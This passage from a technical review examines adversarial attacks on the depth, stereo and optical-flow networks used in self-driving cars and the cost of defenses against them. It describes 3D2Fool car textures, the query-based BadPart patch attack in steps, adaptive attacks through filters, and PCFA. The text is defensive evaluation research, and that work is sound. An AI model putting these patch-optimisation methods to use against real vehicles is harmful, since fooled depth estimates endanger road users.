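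Training with upright boards also leaves out patterns on the road, which perspective flattens much more. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) describes patches that imitate manhole covers and cause a relative depth error of 43 percent. If the camera is 1.65 m above the road and has a focal length of 720 pixels, a cover 0.6 m across and 10 m away is 43 pixels wide but only 7 pixels high. The same pattern on the back of a car at that distance would be 43 pixels high.

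The hardest test of the flat-board assumption is a texture that covers the whole car. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) developed 3D2Fool, which repeats a 128-by-128-pixel pattern over the entire surface of a 3D car model. A differentiable renderer, which turns the model into an image and computes how each pixel depends on the texture, passes the gradient back to the pattern. Like the training attack of Cheng and colleagues, 3D2Fool minimizes the inverse depth over the car.

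They optimized the pattern on 8,400 images from Carla, a driving simulator, taken from all around the car at distances of 3 to 15 m. The images include simulated rain, fog, shadow and glare. The table gives the mean change in the car's estimated depth, and the share of the car's pixels whose estimated depth changed by at least 10 m.

| Network | Random texture | 3D2Fool texture | Pixels changed by at least 10 m |
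|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 3.07 m | 12.75 m | 50 percent |
| DepthHints | 2.83 m | 10.31 m | 41 percent |
| ManyDepth | 1.09 m | 6.78 m | 25 percent |
| RobustDepth | 0.24 m | 2.24 m | 3 percent |

The damage to Monodepth2 depended strongly on the viewing angle. The mean error exceeded 20 m at angles of 60 to 120 and 230 to 300 degrees, roughly the views of the car's two sides. The flat board leaves out these views.

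Zheng and colleagues printed the texture for a 1:24-scale toy Tesla and photographed it with a phone. Monodepth2's error was 10.21 m outdoors and 10.67 m indoors. These errors are at full-size scale because the network estimates depth as if the toy were a full-size car, and a toy 8 cm wide at 0.4 m looks as large as a real car at about 10 m. The test shows that the texture still works when printed and photographed in ordinary light, but a real car would add gloss, dirt and motion.

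None of the four networks had gone through adversarial training. RobustDepth resisted the attacks best, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its training on images with simulated bad weather. Similarly, a flow network became more resistant to optimized snow after training on random snow. But the four depth networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weather training.

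Cheng and colleagues published their hardening method in 2023, but no published test seems to have combined a full-surface texture with one of their hardened networks, so their existing results allow only a guess about how well the method would work. A full-surface texture can change every pixel by any amount, whereas the largest area-limited attack in their tests changed a third of the pixels. As the attacked area grew from a twentieth to a third, the area-trained Monodepth2's error rose only from 0.18 to 0.52 m, so the network might still resist the texture fairly well from behind. Its errors on unseen cars and its lack of training on side views suggest much less protection from other directions.

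The missing experiment would need to test two textures, one optimized against the original network and one against the hardened network, and measure the error separately at each viewing angle. If the hardened network resisted both textures from behind but failed from the side, the flat board would be the likely cause. If it also failed from behind, the share of altered pixels or the single training photograph would be a better explanation.

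Trainers could also replace the board with a rendered three-dimensional car. The reconstruction loss of Cheng and colleagues doesn't require a flat object. A renderer can draw the same car for both cameras, and each point on its surface then shifts by f · B / Z, as points on the board do. The work on 3D2Fool weakens Cheng and colleagues' objection that 3D objects would need a highly realistic simulator, because a texture optimized with a fairly simple renderer still fooled Monodepth2 after printing. The main drawback would be that every step of the training attack has to pass through the renderer.

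## What hardening costs in clean accuracy and computing

Adversarial training already takes several times as much computing as ordinary training, and rendering a car at every training step would add to that. Hardening also tends to make a network less accurate on clean images. In the experiments on depth, stereo and flow, the increase in error ranges from zero to almost 100%.

### Clean errors before and after

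The table gives errors on unaltered KITTI images, measured against the true depth or flow. The depth figures are mean absolute errors, and the flow figures are mean end-point errors.

| Network and training | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, fine-tuned with reconstruction | 2.125 m | 2.160 m | 2 percent |
| DepthHints, fine-tuned with reconstruction | 2.021 m | 2.123 m | 5 percent |
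| Monodepth2, adversarial training from scratch | 2.125 m | 2.468 m | 16 percent |
| Monodepth2, fine-tuned with the contrastive loss | 2.125 m | 3.218 m | 51 percent |
| RAFT, limit 0.002 | 5.47 pixels | 5.96 pixels | 9 percent |
| RAFT, limit 0.005 | 5.47 pixels | 7.13 pixels | 30 percent |
| RAFT, limit 0.01 | 5.47 pixels | 8.96 pixels | 64 percent |
| RAFT, limit 0.02 | 5.47 pixels | 10.15 pixels | 86 percent |

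Cheng and colleagues write that reconstruction and pseudo-labels harden a network with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and their results support this. Schrodi and colleagues call the loss minor for RAFT but not for robust FlowNetC, which lost much more clean accuracy. Their description of RAFT is hard to accept, because its clean error rose by up to 86 percent. After fine-tuning at the largest limit, RAFT was about as inaccurate as FlowNet2, a 2017 network that has an error of 10.07 pixels on larger versions of the same images. The increase looks small only next to the errors under attack, which reach about 40 pixels.

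For stereo, Wong and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning with a perturbation limit of 0.002 left PSMNet and AANet essentially as accurate as copies fine-tuned only on clean images. At larger limits, the error rose by "≈ 0.4%", which probably means 0.4 percentage points, since they measure error as the percentage of wrong pixels. The original networks got 1.15 to 3.27 percent of pixels wrong, so the increase would be about an eighth to a third of their error.

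### Where the depth error grows

The mean absolute error doesn't show how errors shift between near and distant surfaces. After reconstruction training, Monodepth2's root-mean-square error rose 4 percent, from 4.631 to 4.819 m, while its mean relative error fell slightly, from 0.106 to 0.105. The relative error divides each pixel's error by its true depth, so an error of 1 m counts ten times as much at 5 m as at 50 m. The rise in absolute error and fall in relative error mean that the network became a little worse on distant surfaces and a little better on near ones.

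Pseudo-labels had the opposite effect. The relative error rose to 0.110, while the mean absolute error, at 2.162 m, and the root-mean-square error barely changed. As expected, squared depth error favors distant surfaces and reconstruction favors near ones. Reconstruction is the better choice for a car because it loses accuracy on distant surfaces, where the car has more time to react. The differences are small, though, and each comes from a single training run.

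On DepthHints, training with pseudo-labels did not reduce clean accuracy, with an error of 2.015 m compared with 2.021 m for the original network. Reconstruction made the network more robust under nearly every attack but 5 percent less accurate. The choice of target on DepthHints is therefore a tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness, while on Monodepth2 reconstruction gave more robustness at the same clean error.

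Training from scratch made networks more robust than fine-tuning did, especially against stronger attacks, but the clean error was 14 percent higher. A fine-tuned network makes 20 passes through clean images, then three through attacked ones. A network trained from scratch makes all 20 passes through images with a car pasted in the middle, and may learn to expect one there.

Some of the increase may come from the change in training data rather than the attacks, because the original networks learned from both stereo pairs and video, while the hardening runs used only stereo pairs. Training a copy on clean stereo pairs for the same number of passes would show how much the change in data contributed.

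### Why RAFT lost more than Monodepth2

A larger perturbation limit made RAFT less accurate. The four fine-tuned versions had the same training pairs, learning rate and number of steps, so the limit must account for almost all of the 4.2-pixel gap between the versions trained at 0.002 and 0.02. But the limit doesn't explain why flow lost more accuracy than depth. Cheng and colleagues also hardened Monodepth2 with PGD at a limit of 0.1, five times the largest limit for flow, and its clean error rose by only 2 percent, to 2.169 m.

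The most likely cause is how much of the image the attack changes. The pasted car covers only about 5% of each training image, while the flow attack changes every pixel of both frames. Clean pairs also make up only half of each batch. Hardening Monodepth2 against PGD on the whole image would test this explanation.

The amount of training data matters too, but it can't fully explain the differences in lost accuracy. RAFT trained on far fewer images than Monodepth2, but the stereo networks trained on even fewer and lost little accuracy. The stereo networks had earlier training on KITTI and faced a weaker attack during adversarial training. Their test was also easier, because their test pairs came from the same edition of KITTI as their training pairs. RAFT trained on the 2012 edition, which shows mostly static streets, and was tested on the 2015 edition, which has many moving cars. PSMNet and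 DeepPruner also trained on image crops, which gave them some variety that the flow networks lacked.

The stereo measure is also less sensitive to small errors. If fine-tuning raises a pixel's disparity error from 0.5 to 2.5 pixels, the pixel still counts as correct because the threshold is 3 pixels. In a flow network, the end-point error at that pixel would rise by the full 2 pixels.

### Does a second image soften the trade-off?

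In classification, the loss of clean accuracy is so common that *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, describes it as an inherent characteristic of adversarial training. One explanation is that networks use faint cues that are informative on clean images but easy for an attacker to change. Suppose a depth network has two independent cues for the distance of a car. The size of the car gives the distance with a typical error of 1 m, and a faint texture gives it with an error of 0.5 m. The best combination of the two has an error of

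$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/1^2+1/0.5^2}}\approx 0.45\ \text{m}$$

If an attacker can set the faint texture at will, a robust network has to ignore it, which raises its error on clean images to 1 m.

Wong and colleagues argue that stereo networks avoid most of this loss. Where both cameras see a textured surface, the two images determine the disparity, so the network can find it by matching instead of learning it from other scenes. Training only teaches the network to fill in surfaces where matching fails. They think adversarial training leaves a stereo network's matching mostly intact, though it can damage the filters of a single-image network.

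A simplified calculation agrees with the finding that clean accuracy fell only at the larger attack limits. If the brightness of a surface changes by s per pixel, and the attacker raises one image by ε and lowers the other by ε, the best match moves by 2ε/s pixels. At a limit of 0.02, the match moves by 0.4 pixels on a strong edge with s = 0.1 and by 4 pixels on a faint texture with s = 0.01. A robust network can therefore keep using strong edges but has to stop using faint texture, even though that texture gives the right disparity on clean images. At a limit of 0.002, the match on the faint texture moves by only 0.4 pixels, so the network should lose little clean accuracy.

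The other experiments give the argument less support. Flow networks also have two views of most surfaces, and RAFT matches them explicitly, yet its clean error nearly doubled. Among the stereo networks, PSMNet has no explicit matching step, so by this argument it should have lost more accuracy than AANet, but at a limit of 0.002 neither had a noticeable loss. Monodepth2 has only one image and should have lost the most accuracy, but it lost almost none, although the small attacked area makes it a weak counterexample. A second image probably helps on well-textured surfaces, but the small loss of accuracy in stereo may be due as much to the weak training attack and the forgiving error measure as to the second image.

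Comparisons between different flow networks also suggest a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Schmalfuss and colleagues found that accurate networks such as RAFT and GMA were the least robust to their L2 attack, while SpyNet, an older network that works on a pyramid of shrunken images, was the most robust and the least accurate. But these networks differ in many ways besides accuracy, and the pattern doesn't hold for patch attacks. Robust FlowNetC was both more accurate and more resistant to patches than FlowNetC, because a wider view of the scene helps with both.

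Hardening can even improve clean results when the fragile cues don't help with the task. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes image encoders that were adversarially fine-tuned at a limit of 4/255. The hardened CLIP encoders did 3 to 7 percent better than the originals at judging which clean images look alike to people. People don't notice faint pixel patterns, so an encoder that is insensitive to them matches human judgment more often. Depth estimation is different because fine texture carries information about distance.

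### Losses that an average can hide

Cheng and colleagues averaged clean error over whole images, which could hide errors like those Zhao and colleagues saw a hardened network make on an unaltered car. Monodepth2's average error rose by 0.035 m after reconstruction training. If vehicles made up 5% of the measured pixels and accounted for the entire increase, their average error would have risen by 0.7 m. If the increase were spread evenly, every pixel's error would have risen by 0.035 m, which would be harmless.

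The segmentation network that Cheng and colleagues used to find impossible scenes could also separate vehicles from the rest of the street. Clean error on vehicles at each distance would be a much better safety measure than the average clean error over all pixels.

### A weight between clean accuracy and robustness

A trainer can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, a method from classification, adds a second term to the ordinary loss on clean images:

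$$L=L_{base}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,L_{reg}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term measures the error on the clean image x, the second measures how far the attack moves the output, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. Suppose a car is 10 m away and a network can learn one of two behaviors. With behavior A, it estimates 10.2 m on the clean image and 13.2 m under attack. With behavior B, it estimates 11 m and 11.5 m. Using absolute differences, the loss is 0.2 + 3λ for A and 1 + 0.5λ for B, so training favors A, which is more accurate on the clean image, if λ is below 0.32, and the more stable B if λ is above 0.32.

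Vasilescu, Neacșu and Faur (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing*, tested this weight on networks that remove haze from photographs. Dehazing is also per-pixel regression, since the network outputs a color for every pixel. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels for a small network, DehazeFormer-T, after fine-tuning at a limit of 1/255. Higher PSNR is better, and a drop of 3 decibels means the mean squared error has doubled.

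| Training | Clean images | Attack, limit 1/255 | Attack, limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 33.71 | 16.26 | 13.35 |
| TRADES, λ = 0.1 | 33.65 | 17.06 | 13.73 |
| TRADES, λ = 0.5 | 32.19 | 23.48 | 16.69 |
| TRADES, λ = 1.0 | 30.92 | 26.47 | 19.80 |
| Plain adversarial training | 31.48 | 26.54 | 19.44 |

With the weight λ at 0.1, the network kept its clean accuracy but gained almost no robustness. At 1.0, the mean squared error under the weaker attack fell to about a tenth, but the error on clean images nearly doubled. Plain adversarial training did slightly better than λ = 1.0 on both measures. Vasilescu and colleagues chose 0.5 as the best value. Tuning λ shifts the balance between clean accuracy and robustness but does not remove the trade-off. Its effect can also differ between networks. On MB-TaylorFormer, λ = 0.5 gave almost the same results as plain adversarial training,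 so λ needs to be tuned for each network.

The loss of clean accuracy also depended on the test images. On 50 satellite photographs from outside the training data, two of the three hardened dehazing networks were slightly better than the originals on clean images, and the third was 3.3 decibels worse. Cheng and colleagues measured the loss on KITTI, which the networks had also trained on, so it could be larger or smaller in another city.

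Another way to set the balance is to change the share of clean images in training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varies this share for classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Doubling the weight of clean images raised clean accuracy from 92.1 to 92.8 percent on a small network and from 94.2 to 94.6 percent on a larger one. Accuracy under an attack at 8/255 rose by 1.4 points on the small network and fell by 1.6 on the larger one, so giving clean images more weight doesn't always reduce robustness. RAFT lost a lot of clean accuracy, so it is an obvious candidate for a mix other than half clean and half attacked images.

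Methods are easiest to compare when they lose the same amount of clean accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) makes this comparison for networks that recognize a place by finding a matching photograph. Plain adversarial training produced no usable network within a limit of 5 points of lost clean accuracy. The paper's own method kept 47 and 55 percent accuracy under attack on two models while losing less than 5 points. Plain adversarial training eventually reached higher peaks of 56 and 58 percent, but it overtook the paper's method only after losing 13 to 14 points of clean accuracy. A ranking based only on the most robust version of each network would have put plain training first.

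### Computing time

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step on the same images. If the attack computes a separate perturbation for every image, using ten PGD steps makes training take about 11 times as much computation.

Cheng and colleagues reduce this computation by using one pattern on the car for many scenes. They optimize the pattern on 12 scenes at a time and train the network on 32. If they compute one new pattern for each training batch, ten optimization steps process 120 images for every 32 training images, so the network processes nearly five times as many images as in ordinary training. Fine-tuning for three passes took about 10 hours on one Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Training from scratch for 20 passes took about 70 hours. Fine-tuning is the sensible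 default for depth because it takes a seventh of the time and loses much less clean accuracy, though the result is less robust.

The flow experiments needed far more computing per training step. Schrodi and colleagues followed the attack procedure of Wong and colleagues, who used 40 attack steps. If Schrodi and colleagues also used 40, each training step processed 40 image pairs for the attack and two for training, 21 times as many as the two pairs in ordinary training.

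Wong and colleagues avoided this extra computing time by generating the stereo attacks only once. On an older graphics card, an FGSM perturbation took 0.87 seconds per pair on average, so all 160 training pairs took a little over two minutes. Recomputing the perturbations in each of the 150 passes would have taken nearly six hours. With I-FGSM, at 29.68 seconds per pair, this would have increased to more than eight days for each network and limit, or about 14 weeks for all twelve combinations.

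### Large pretrained encoders

*Dithering Defense* describes adversarial training as computationally prohibitive for large-scale pretraining. That is plausible if an attack multiplies the computation in a training run that already needs a large cluster. Fine-tuning an existing encoder for a few passes takes much less computation, but still a lot for the largest models. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an encoder with 7 billion weights that stays frozen while small added networks learn depth estimation and other tasks.

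Freezing the encoder normally reduces the compute needed for training, because the trainer needs no backward pass through it and can compute each image's features once and store them. Neither shortcut works with an adversarial attack, because the encoder has to process the changed image again at every attack step, and the gradient has to pass back through the whole encoder to reach the pixels. Each attack step therefore takes about as much compute as a training step for the full model, even if the trainer hardens only a small depth head.

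Hardening only the head may not work well either. Vasilescu and colleagues trained just the last layer of DehazeFormer-T and got the worst clean result of all their methods, 27.72 decibels, and only 19.46 under the weaker attack. Adding a trainable scaling factor after each block and adjusting the network's bias values, which changed 0.12 percent of its weights, gave 29.08 clean and 25.44 under the same attack. On MB-TaylorFormer, this method gained almost nothing under attack. Small changes spread through an encoder could therefore harden it with fewer weights to store and update, but only for some designs. They would not reduce the computation needed for the attack.

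The loss of clean accuracy also matters more for a shared encoder, because it affects every task that uses the encoder. In the test on DINO, hardening the encoder raised the clean depth error by about 11 percent. Cleaning the input image instead can also raise the clean error. In *Dithering Defense*, strong denoising with a diffusion model raised the DINOv2 depth estimator's clean error from 0.55 to 0.79, and blurring raised it to 0.68. Both raised it more than dithering to three levels per color did. Dithering to four levels left the clean error at 0.55, but under the strongest of the three attacks the error rose to 1.24, compared with 0.87 for three levels. The number of levels has much the same role as λ in training, except that an engineer can change it without retraining.

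## Attacks designed against hardened networks

The error measured under an attack is a lower bound on the error an attacker could cause, because the attack may have missed worse perturbations. The bound is loosest when the attack ignores the defense. Scheurer and colleagues tested two defenses that filter images before they reach a flow network. Both detect blocks of the image with unusually strong contrast, where an adversarial patch is likely to be. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) darkens these blocks, and inpainting with Laplacian prior (ILP) fills them in with surrounding colors.

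Patches optimized for FlowNetC alone changed the flow outside the patch by 73.74 pixels without a filter, 3.75 with LGS and 4.66 with ILP. When Scheurer and colleagues optimized new patches through the filters, the change rose to 23.36 pixels with LGS and 55.26 with ILP. An attack like this, designed against the defended network, is called an adaptive attack. ILP had looked like a strong defense only because the first patches were not optimized against it.

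### What an adaptive test requires

The attack needs the gradient of the complete defended system. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1. Moving a value from 0.51 to 0.52 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But moving it from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value by 0.1. An attacker can get around the zero gradient by applying the rounding in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass. Scheurer and colleagues did this for the yes-or-no decisions in the two filters.

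Adversarial training changes only the network's weights, so an attacker can still compute gradients as usual. An attack designed against the hardened network has to use that network's gradients. The road test of the hardened Monodepth2 did not test such an attack, because both networks received the same frames of one printed pattern.

The attack's objective also has to match the reported error. Cheng and colleagues' attack minimizes the mean of (1/D)², where D is the estimated depth, but they report the mean absolute error. Suppose two pixels are 10 m away. A pattern that moves both estimates to 14 m gives an objective of 0.0051 and a mean error of 4 m. A pattern that leaves one estimate at 10 m and moves the other to 20 m gives an objective of 0.0063 and a mean error of 5 m. The first pattern has the lower objective although it causes less error, so a better search could lower the reported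 error.

An attack's search needs enough steps and several random starts. In the tests of CosPGD on RAFT, 40 steps of ordinary PGD came much closer to the target than 10 steps did. Restarts help when the result depends on where the search begins. If one run has a 20 percent chance of finding a strong pattern, ten independent runs have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one.

Finally, the tester has to check for masked gradients. An attack on a hardened network may fail because few harmful perturbations exist, or because the gradient seldom points toward them. Only the first is robustness. Three comparisons can expose the difference:

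- A larger perturbation limit should never lower the error.
- An attack that uses the network's gradients should do at least as much damage as one that uses only its outputs.
- An attack computed for the hardened network should do at least as much damage as a pattern borrowed from another network, because the attacker could have borrowed it too.

The stereo networks that Wong and colleagues fine-tuned at the smallest perturbation limit fail the last comparison, because perturbations computed before fine-tuning did more damage than those recomputed afterward. PatchHunter's search doesn't use gradients, so rerunning it against retrained stereo networks avoids this problem, but it can only find patterns within its own collection.

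### L2-PGD, APGD and Square on the hardened depth networks

Cheng and colleagues attacked Monodepth2 with several methods not used in training, including APGD and Square Attack. APGD is a version of PGD that starts with large steps, shortens them when progress stalls and returns to the best point found so far. It belongs to AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing classifiers. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs. It changes one randomly chosen square of the image at a time and keeps the change if it makes the output worse.

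The table gives the mean depth error in meters for the original network and for three versions trained on area-limited attacks. The PGD figures are from the main comparison, and both PGD methods used 10 steps.

| Attack | Original | Reconstruction | Pseudo-label | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-PGD, limit 8 | 1.40 | 0.29 | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| L2-PGD, limit 16 | 6.49 | 0.60 | 2.52 | 1.44 |
| L2-PGD, limit 24 | 13.02 | 0.93 | 3.61 | 2.92 |
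| PGD, limit 0.05 | 4.74 | 0.82 | 1.29 | 6.61 |
| APGD, limit 0.05 | 5.56 | 0.42 | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| PGD, limit 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 2.53 | 12.74 |
| APGD, limit 0.1 | 10.22 | 0.93 | 3.28 | 4.58 |
| Square, limit 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The L2 results pass the first comparison because the error rises with the limit on every network. A limit of 8 lets the attacker turn about 21 pixels from black to white, and a limit of 16 allows about 85. But ten steps are few for a final test, so an attack with more steps could produce higher errors on the hardened networks.

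The APGD results are harder to trust. APGD is nominally the stronger attack, but at a limit of 0.1 it caused an error of 0.93 m on the reconstruction network, while plain PGD caused 1.53 m in ten steps. Both attacks could change each pixel value by the same amount, so APGD failed to find perturbations that were available to it. Cheng and colleagues write that attacks with this limit cause less than 1 m of error on their hardened models, but their PGD result contradicts this.

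APGD was weaker than PGD in five of the eight comparisons. The choice of attack can even change whether a defense appears to help or hurt. Under APGD at 0.1, contrastive training seems to cut the original network's error by more than half, from 10.22 to 4.58 m, but under PGD it raises the error slightly, from 11.68 to 12.74 m.

Cheng and colleagues don't state the loss, the number of steps or the number of restarts for APGD, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. AutoAttack's standard losses need class scores, which a depth network doesn't have, and a poor replacement would weaken the attack. If the random scenes change from step to step, APGD could also shorten its steps too early, because the objective may get worse when the new scenes are harder to attack. Different test scenes may explain part of the gap, but they probably don't explain a factor of nearly three on the contrastive network.

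The safest comparison uses the higher of the two errors for each network. At a limit of 0.1, these errors are 1.53 m for reconstruction, 3.28 m for pseudo-labels and 12.74 m for contrastive training. Reconstruction still clearly has the lowest error, but its true worst case is unknown.

Square Attack can't show that any of these defenses works, because it barely affects even the original, undefended Monodepth2. After 5,000 queries to that network, it caused an error of only 0.92 m, while PGD caused 11.68 m with the same limit.

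### Patterns borrowed from other networks

Cheng and colleagues also optimized a pattern against each version of Monodepth2 and applied it to the others. The attack could alter a tenth of the car's pixels. Each row of the table shows the network that the pattern was made for, and each column shows the network under attack. The errors are in meters.

| Pattern made for | Original | Reconstruction | Pseudo-label | Contrastive |
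|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.35 |
| Reconstruction | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Pseudo-label | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive | 2.65 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 1.75 |

The highest error in each column should come from the pattern made for that network, and it does for every network except the one trained with reconstruction. For that network, the pattern made for the pseudo-label network caused a slightly higher error (0.29 m) than the direct attack (0.25 m). The 4 cm gap could be chance, but the simple patch in the middle of the car also caused a higher error on this network than the direct attack.

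Patterns made for the reconstruction network did little damage to any network. Cheng and colleagues consider this an advantage of the reconstruction network, since an attacker can't reuse such patterns against other networks. It could equally mean that the search found only weak patterns, either because the network has few weaknesses or because its gradients didn't lead the search to them.

Attacks also normally fail to transfer between undefended networks. In Liu and colleagues' tests on stereo networks, 66 of 72 transfers failed when the patches targeted the first matching scores, and all 72 failed when they targeted the refined scores or the final disparity. Still, testing with borrowed patterns does rule out the easiest attack on the hardened Monodepth2, which is to reuse a pattern made for the published original.

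### BadPart, and the defenses it faced

A better test without gradients was available. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BadPart*, describe a patch attack built for depth and flow networks that needs only their output maps. The first author also led the work on hardening depth networks. The attack works as follows:

1. It fills the patch with vertical stripes in random colors.
2. It picks a small square inside the patch. After an initial phase, it favors places where the network's error is already large.
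3. It adds 20 random noise patterns to the square, one at a time, and records how much each one changes the network's error.
4. It adds the noise patterns together, weighting each by the change it caused. The sum approximates the gradient, so the attack moves the square's colors in that direction.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the error stops rising, then picks another square.

A patch of 80 × 80 pixels has 19,200 color values, but the first squares contain only about 480. The 20 noise patterns therefore estimate the direction much better than they would for the whole patch.

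The table shows how the original Monodepth2's depth errors grew with the number of queries. The patch covered 2 percent of the image. Errors are in meters, measured inside the patch and compared with a plain black patch at the same place.

| Queries | One patch for many scenes | One patch for a single image |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| 30,000 | 12.3 | 24.2 |
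| 50,000 | 19.4 | 51.0 |
| 100,000 | 28.4 | 76.9 |
| 300,000 | 66.2 | not reported |

For many scenes, the patch caused only about 3 percent as much error after 5,000 queries as it did after 300,000, so a test that stopped at 5,000 would have made Monodepth2 look fairly robust. Square Attack's budget was probably also far too small, although its errors aren't directly comparable because it made small changes to the whole car. Random search can still be effective. Patch-RS, a patch attack closely related to Square Attack, caused an error of 78.5 m with up to a million queries.

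BadPart's targets were the depth networks Monodepth2, DepthHints, SQLDepth and PlaneDepth, and the flow networks FlowNetC, FlowNet2 and PWC-Net. None of them was hardened. In *BadPart*, Cheng and colleagues considered several defenses but measured only two:

- Blacklight looks for a series of suspiciously similar queries. BadPart added random noise to its queries, and Blacklight detected none of them, even after 800,000.
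- LGS altered about a quarter of the area of clean images and changed the networks' predictions by 23 percent on average. The paper rejects it for this reason and reports no result for LGS under attack.

*BadPart* concludes that no existing defense both stops the attack and preserves accuracy on clean images. That conclusion is too strong because the paper does not test the attack on hardened networks. Such a test would take little compute, since 300,000 queries to Monodepth2 took half an hour on one graphics card.

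BadPart is a weaker test for flow networks than for depth networks. On the depth network Monodepth2, its 2 percent patch caused 89.8 m of error, almost as much as the 91.0 m caused by an attack that uses gradients. On the flow network FlowNet2, it caused 32 pixels of error, compared with 725 for the gradient attack, and on PWC-Net it caused 5, compared with 149. A hardened flow network could therefore withstand BadPart and still fail badly against an attacker who has its weights.

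### Two gaps in the depth tests

Cheng and colleagues measured errors under attack relative to the network's own output on the clean input, so a hardened network could get a low error even if it misjudges an unaltered car, as in Zhao and colleagues' example.

Measuring damage against the clean output instead of the true flow can also make a defense look worse than it is. Scheurer and colleagues report in their supplement that RAFT with the LGS filter had an error of 1.42 pixels against the true flow on clean images and 0.94 under attack. The filter had damaged the clean images, and a patch with strong contrast drew it away from the rest of the scene. Although the attack improved the flow, the output differed from the clean output by 1.46 pixels, which counts as damage under this measure.

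The pasting formula gives the pasted car's true distance, so testers could report the error against that distance, with and without the pattern, as well as the shift between the two outputs.

The other gap is that the attacks are designed only to make the car look farther away. *BadPart* shows that making something look closer is possible on at least one commercial system. After 50,000 queries to Google's online portrait depth service, a patch lowered the estimated distance within the patch area by 43.5 percent.

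Errors in meters would understate an attack that makes objects look closer. If a car is 10 m away, making it look closer can cause at most 10 m of error, while making it look farther can cause several times as much. The share of pixels whose estimated depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth treats both directions alike, since estimates of 8 m and 12.5 m are both off by that factor. Reconstruction training might protect against attacks in both directions, because its loss also penalizes underestimates.

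### Patches and filters on Robust FlowNetC

Scheurer and colleagues tested Robust FlowNetC, the version with the wider receptive field, more carefully. They optimized patches for the network alone and for the network behind each filter. The table gives the mean change in flow outside the patch, in pixels.

| Patch made for | No filter | LGS filter | ILP filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.78 | 2.97 | 3.11 |
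| Network with LGS | 0.46 | 3.27 | 4.21 |
| Network with ILP | 1.02 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

Scheurer and colleagues call the patches in the last two rows "defense-aware", but the defense they mean is the filters. Robust FlowNetC's defense is its architecture, which has ordinary gradients, so the patch made for the network alone is already an adaptive attack on it. The 1.78-pixel result therefore supports the redesign.

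Both filters made Robust FlowNetC worse. The matched patches changed its flow by 3.27 pixels with LGS and 3.25 with ILP. As with RAFT, much of this change comes from the damage the filter does to clean images. With LGS, the error against the true flow was 13.13 pixels on clean images and 11.68 under the matched attack, compared with 11.10 on clean images without a filter.

The attacks in the table also fail one test of a strong attack. Against ILP, the patch made for LGS did more damage than the patch made for ILP, and against LGS, the ILP patch did more damage than the LGS patch. Scheurer and colleagues take this as evidence that the patches transfer between filters. It also shows that the search against each filter missed stronger patches.

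Scheurer and colleagues ran an unusually wide search, which for most networks covered ten combinations of optimizer, step size and method of keeping colors valid. They trained four patches per combination for 2,500 steps each and reported the average. Across combinations, this average ranged from 8.22 to 76.28 pixels on FlowNetC and from 0.44 to 1.58 on Robust FlowNetC (the main paper gives a slightly higher value, 1.78, for the strongest patches).

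The attack settings that worked best on FlowNetC caused only 0.62 pixels of error on Robust FlowNetC, well under half the error caused by the best settings for the robust network. Reusing the settings tuned on the original network would therefore have overstated the benefit of the redesign. The gap between these two networks is so large that the redesign is still clearly an improvement, but the conclusion might not hold with a smaller gap, such as the one between two hardened depth networks.

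The attack on Robust FlowNetC uses the cosine objective, but the test measures end-point error. Optimizing end-point error directly might find a more harmful patch.

### PCFA, a stronger attack on the whole image

The Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA) of Schmalfuss and colleagues already uses the better objective, for perturbations of the whole image. It searches for the perturbation δ that brings the flow f̌ as close as possible to a target fᵗ, such as zero motion:

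$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{EPE}(\check f,f^{t})+\mu\,\max\big(0,\ \|\delta\|_2^2-\hat\varepsilon^2\big)$$

The second term of PCFA's objective is zero while the perturbation stays within its L2 limit and rises steeply beyond that limit because of its large weight μ. To keep every color valid, PCFA writes the altered image as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimizes w. It runs 20 steps per image pair of L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the objective from earlier gradients.

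The effectiveness of PCFA depends heavily on its objective. On RAFT, with an average distortion of 0.5 percent of the color range, PCFA left the flow 3.54 pixels from the zero-flow target when it minimized the end-point error, 7.46 pixels with squared error, and 32.37 pixels with the cosine objective. The cosine objective failed because a zero vector has no direction, so the perturbation never moved from its starting values.

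PCFA came closer to the target than I-FGSM on all five networks and at all five perturbation sizes. One reason is that Schmalfuss and colleagues gave I-FGSM steps so small that it reaches the perturbation limit only at the last one, leaving no steps to improve the perturbation at that size. The comparison somewhat favors PCFA because it measures perturbations by their L2 size, which PCFA controls directly and I-FGSM does not.

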